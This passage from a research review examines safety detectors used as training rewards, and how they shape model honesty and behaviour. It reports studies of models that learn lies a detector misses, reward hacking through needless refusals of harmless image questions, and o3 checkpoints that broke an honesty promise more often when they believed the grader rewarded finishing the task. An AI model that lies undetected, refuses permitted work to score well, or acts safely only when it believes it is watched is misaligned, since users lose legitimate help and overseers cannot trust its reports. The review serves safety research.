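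In constrained training, where no reviewer corrects false alarms, the consequences would be more serious. If a designer tolerates lies in 1% of answers and the detector catches 90% of them, the right limit on flagged answers is 1.2% when the false positive rate is 0.3%, and 14.8% when it is 14%. If the false positive rate rose from 0.3% to 14% and the designer kept the 1.2% limit, that limit would be far below the false positive rate.

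### Rejecting every flagged answer

SOLiD-Defer, a variant of SOLiD, comes closer to a direct penalty because it leaves out the expensive labellers and gives every flagged answer a negative reward, whether it is a lie or not. In Cundy and Gleave's version, an undetected lie still earns 2 and an unflagged truthful answer 1, but any flagged answer earns −1. For a dataset with 60,000 lies and 60,000 truthful answers, a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, leaving out the labellers avoids 48,600 expensive reviews.

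In Cundy and Gleave's first results, most answers from the trained policies were honest at detection rates between 80% and 90%, as with ordinary SOLiD. Deception rose again between 90% and 100%, and one policy trained at 95% was much more deceptive than the rest. They suggest that false alarms may have been the cause, since raising the detection rate that far also flagged many more truthful answers.

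Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results with models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. SOLiD-Defer closely matched ordinary SOLiD at high detection rates, though it was noisier at low ones. The two methods differ only in how they treat false positives, and the detectors had low false positive rates even when they caught nearly all the lies. The researchers warn that the methods' results could diverge if the data changed.

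With a TPR of 90%, a lie earns an average reward of 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.7. The next table gives the average reward for a truthful answer at several of the false positive rates that Hollinsworth and colleagues measured.

| False positive rate | Average reward for the truth | Advantage over a random lie |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.99 | 1.69 |
| 14% | 0.72 | 1.42 |
| 43% | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| 67% | −0.34 | 0.36 |

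When the detector flags 67% of truthful answers, honesty loses almost four fifths of its advantage. If a refusal earned 0 and was never flagged, it would also score higher on average than a truthful answer. Even at lower rates, the policy gains 2 points whenever it replaces a flagged truthful answer with an unflagged one, so training pushes it towards the truthful answers that the detector accepts.

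Flagged answers can also be useful without a penalty. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) confine what the model learns from flagged answers to a separate set of parameters, then delete those parameters after training (*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*). In small models with simple monitors, this also prevented some cheating that the monitors had missed.

### Refusals as a way to score well

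A model can also satisfy a safety signal without doing what its designers wanted by refusing too much. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, produced this failure in models that had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward, which they call outcome-only, checked the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals, but did not check whether an answer was correct. An answer-aware reward also checked for keywords from a reference answer.

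Researchers trained Qwen3-VL models of four sizes and used a much larger model from the same family to judge the results. When the reward was based only on outcomes, the judge classified 42.6% of the 2-billion-parameter model's responses as reward hacking, which included needless refusals, stock templates and invented descriptions of the image. On questions where it was unclear whether refusing was right, the rate was 48.1%, and the model also refused more often.

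Training caused many of these failures. Hacking was common across all responses, and even more common among those that scored higher on the reward than the starting model's. The reward had therefore risen most where the judge marked the behaviour as wrong.

Larger models did better, but the problem persisted. Under the outcome-only reward, the 32-billion-parameter model had a hacking rate of 18.3%, and the judge rated 54.9% of its responses worse than the starting model's. The answer-aware reward lowered those figures to 11.9% and 26.4%. With that reward, average quality rose slightly at every model size instead of falling. A third reward, which also gave points for keywords describing the image, did worse than the answer-aware one on the smallest model, because mentioning an object earned points whether or not the model had seen it.

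Yao and colleagues also tested how the choice of algorithm affects this failure, using a deliberately bad reward of 5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for everything else. The hacking rate was 48–53% with GRPO and 67–68% with RLOO. RLOO compares each response's reward with the average of the others in its group but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards. If one response in a group of eight uses the phrase, it gets an advantage of 6 under RLOO and 2.6 under GRPO. The GRPO figure would be the same if the phrase earned 50 points, so dividing by the spread limits how much one overvalued response can affect training. A third algorithm, DAPO, was about as vulnerable as RLOO at 2 billion parameters and slightly less vulnerable than GRPO at 8 billion.

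None of these rewards came from a learned safety detector, and the judge was a language model. The results are still relevant to constrained training because they show that refusing does not lower the policy's reward unless a quality signal rewards the answer that the refusal replaces.

Safety training that uses only harmful requests leaves that signal out. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*, trained a small model to write a short prefix that goes before a user's request and steers a larger model towards a safe response. A guard model scored each response 0 if it was unsafe, ½ if borderline and 1 if safe. They warn that a small model trained only on harmful requests can learn to write the same refusal prefix for every input, which would also make the larger model refuse harmless questions.

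To discourage the model from adding a refusal prefix to every answer, Zhang and colleagues mixed in school mathematics problems and scored those for correctness. A model that used the prefix everywhere would lose the entire reward on this harmless half of the training. A wrong answer earned 0, and a correct one earned 0.8 plus up to 0.2 for brevity, so a correct answer of 300 tokens with a maximum of 1,000 earned 0.94. They added the brevity bonus because they had chosen problems that a model already solved reliably, so correctness alone would often have given every answer in a GRPO group the same score.

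### Models that learn to please the grader

In all these cases, training reinforced particular responses that scored too well. A model might instead learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They use "grader" to mean any automated process that scores the model, including a monitor in deployment, so a safety detector would count.

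A reward-seeking model is hard to recognise because it behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders value honesty. In the other's, the grader rewards honesty and the leaders value finishing the task. If the copies behave differently on the same task, the difference shows whether the model follows the grader or OpenAI's leaders.

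Højmark and colleagues avoided the simpler approach of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because models sometimes recognise such a statement as a test. Describing only one party's preference also failed in early trials, because the models assumed that the other parties wanted the same thing. To check the final method, they trained models to please a known party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

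They then tested checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish the work only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
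| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the model's belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and about 68 in the late one. Averaged across 14 coding evaluations, the model's preference for the grader's code style over that of users or developers also grew during training, while its preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

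Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. A version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

The result may not generalize. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course participant writing as vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training on automatically checkable tasks. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, most of which involved coding. They can't rule out that something in the documents favoured one party.

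If a model follows its grader in this way, a low flagged rate is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The late o3 checkpoint was honest 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A safety detector in the reward could similarly lead a model to behave safely while it believes the detector affects its reward, and the flagged rate would not show whether the model would continue to do so once it believed otherwise.

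### Why such traits spread

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple rule for predicting which behaviours GRPO will make more common. In each batch, a behaviour gains weight in proportion to

share of responses that show it × their average advantage

where the advantage is GRPO's standardised score. The developers could therefore estimate from the model before reinforcement learning which behaviours would grow, and they compared such predictions with the results of 318 training runs. They used the predictions to design filters and reward changes against habits such as unnecessary formatting.

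The same arithmetic suggests why a general strategy like reward-seeking might spread. Suppose 1% of responses in every training environment contain reasoning about what the grader will reward, with an average advantage of 0.5. In one environment, another 1% use a trick that works only there, with an advantage of 1. If that is the only environment, the trick gains 0.01 in weight per batch, twice as much as the general strategy's 0.005. With 100 equally common environments, the trick appears in only 0.01% of all responses and gains 0.0001 per batch, while the general strategy still gains 0.005, 50 times as much.

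*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, develops Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In its toy model, reward-seeking can take over when training is varied enough, even if it is very rare at first. This result doesn't establish that real training works the same way, and the failure to find reward-seeking in Olmo 3 is a reason for caution.

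A trait that happens to accompany good answers can also spread during training, even if neither the quality proxy nor the detector measures it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracked features of a model's internal activations while GRPO trained it on school mathematics, with a reward only for correct answers. A feature's correlation with reward at the start was associated with whether it became more or less common, though the size of the change varied.

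When training uses a safety detector, the rule is useful only if developers apply it separately to detected and undetected lies. Cundy and Gleave's rewards are 1 for a truthful answer, −1 for a detected lie and 2 for an undetected lie. Suppose a policy gives truthful answers 90% of the time, detected lies 7% and undetected lies 3%, so that its average reward is 0.89. Lies average −0.1 overall, which is 0.99 below the mean, so a developer who tracked lying as one behaviour would expect it to decline. But undetected lies are 1.11 above the mean and will become more common.
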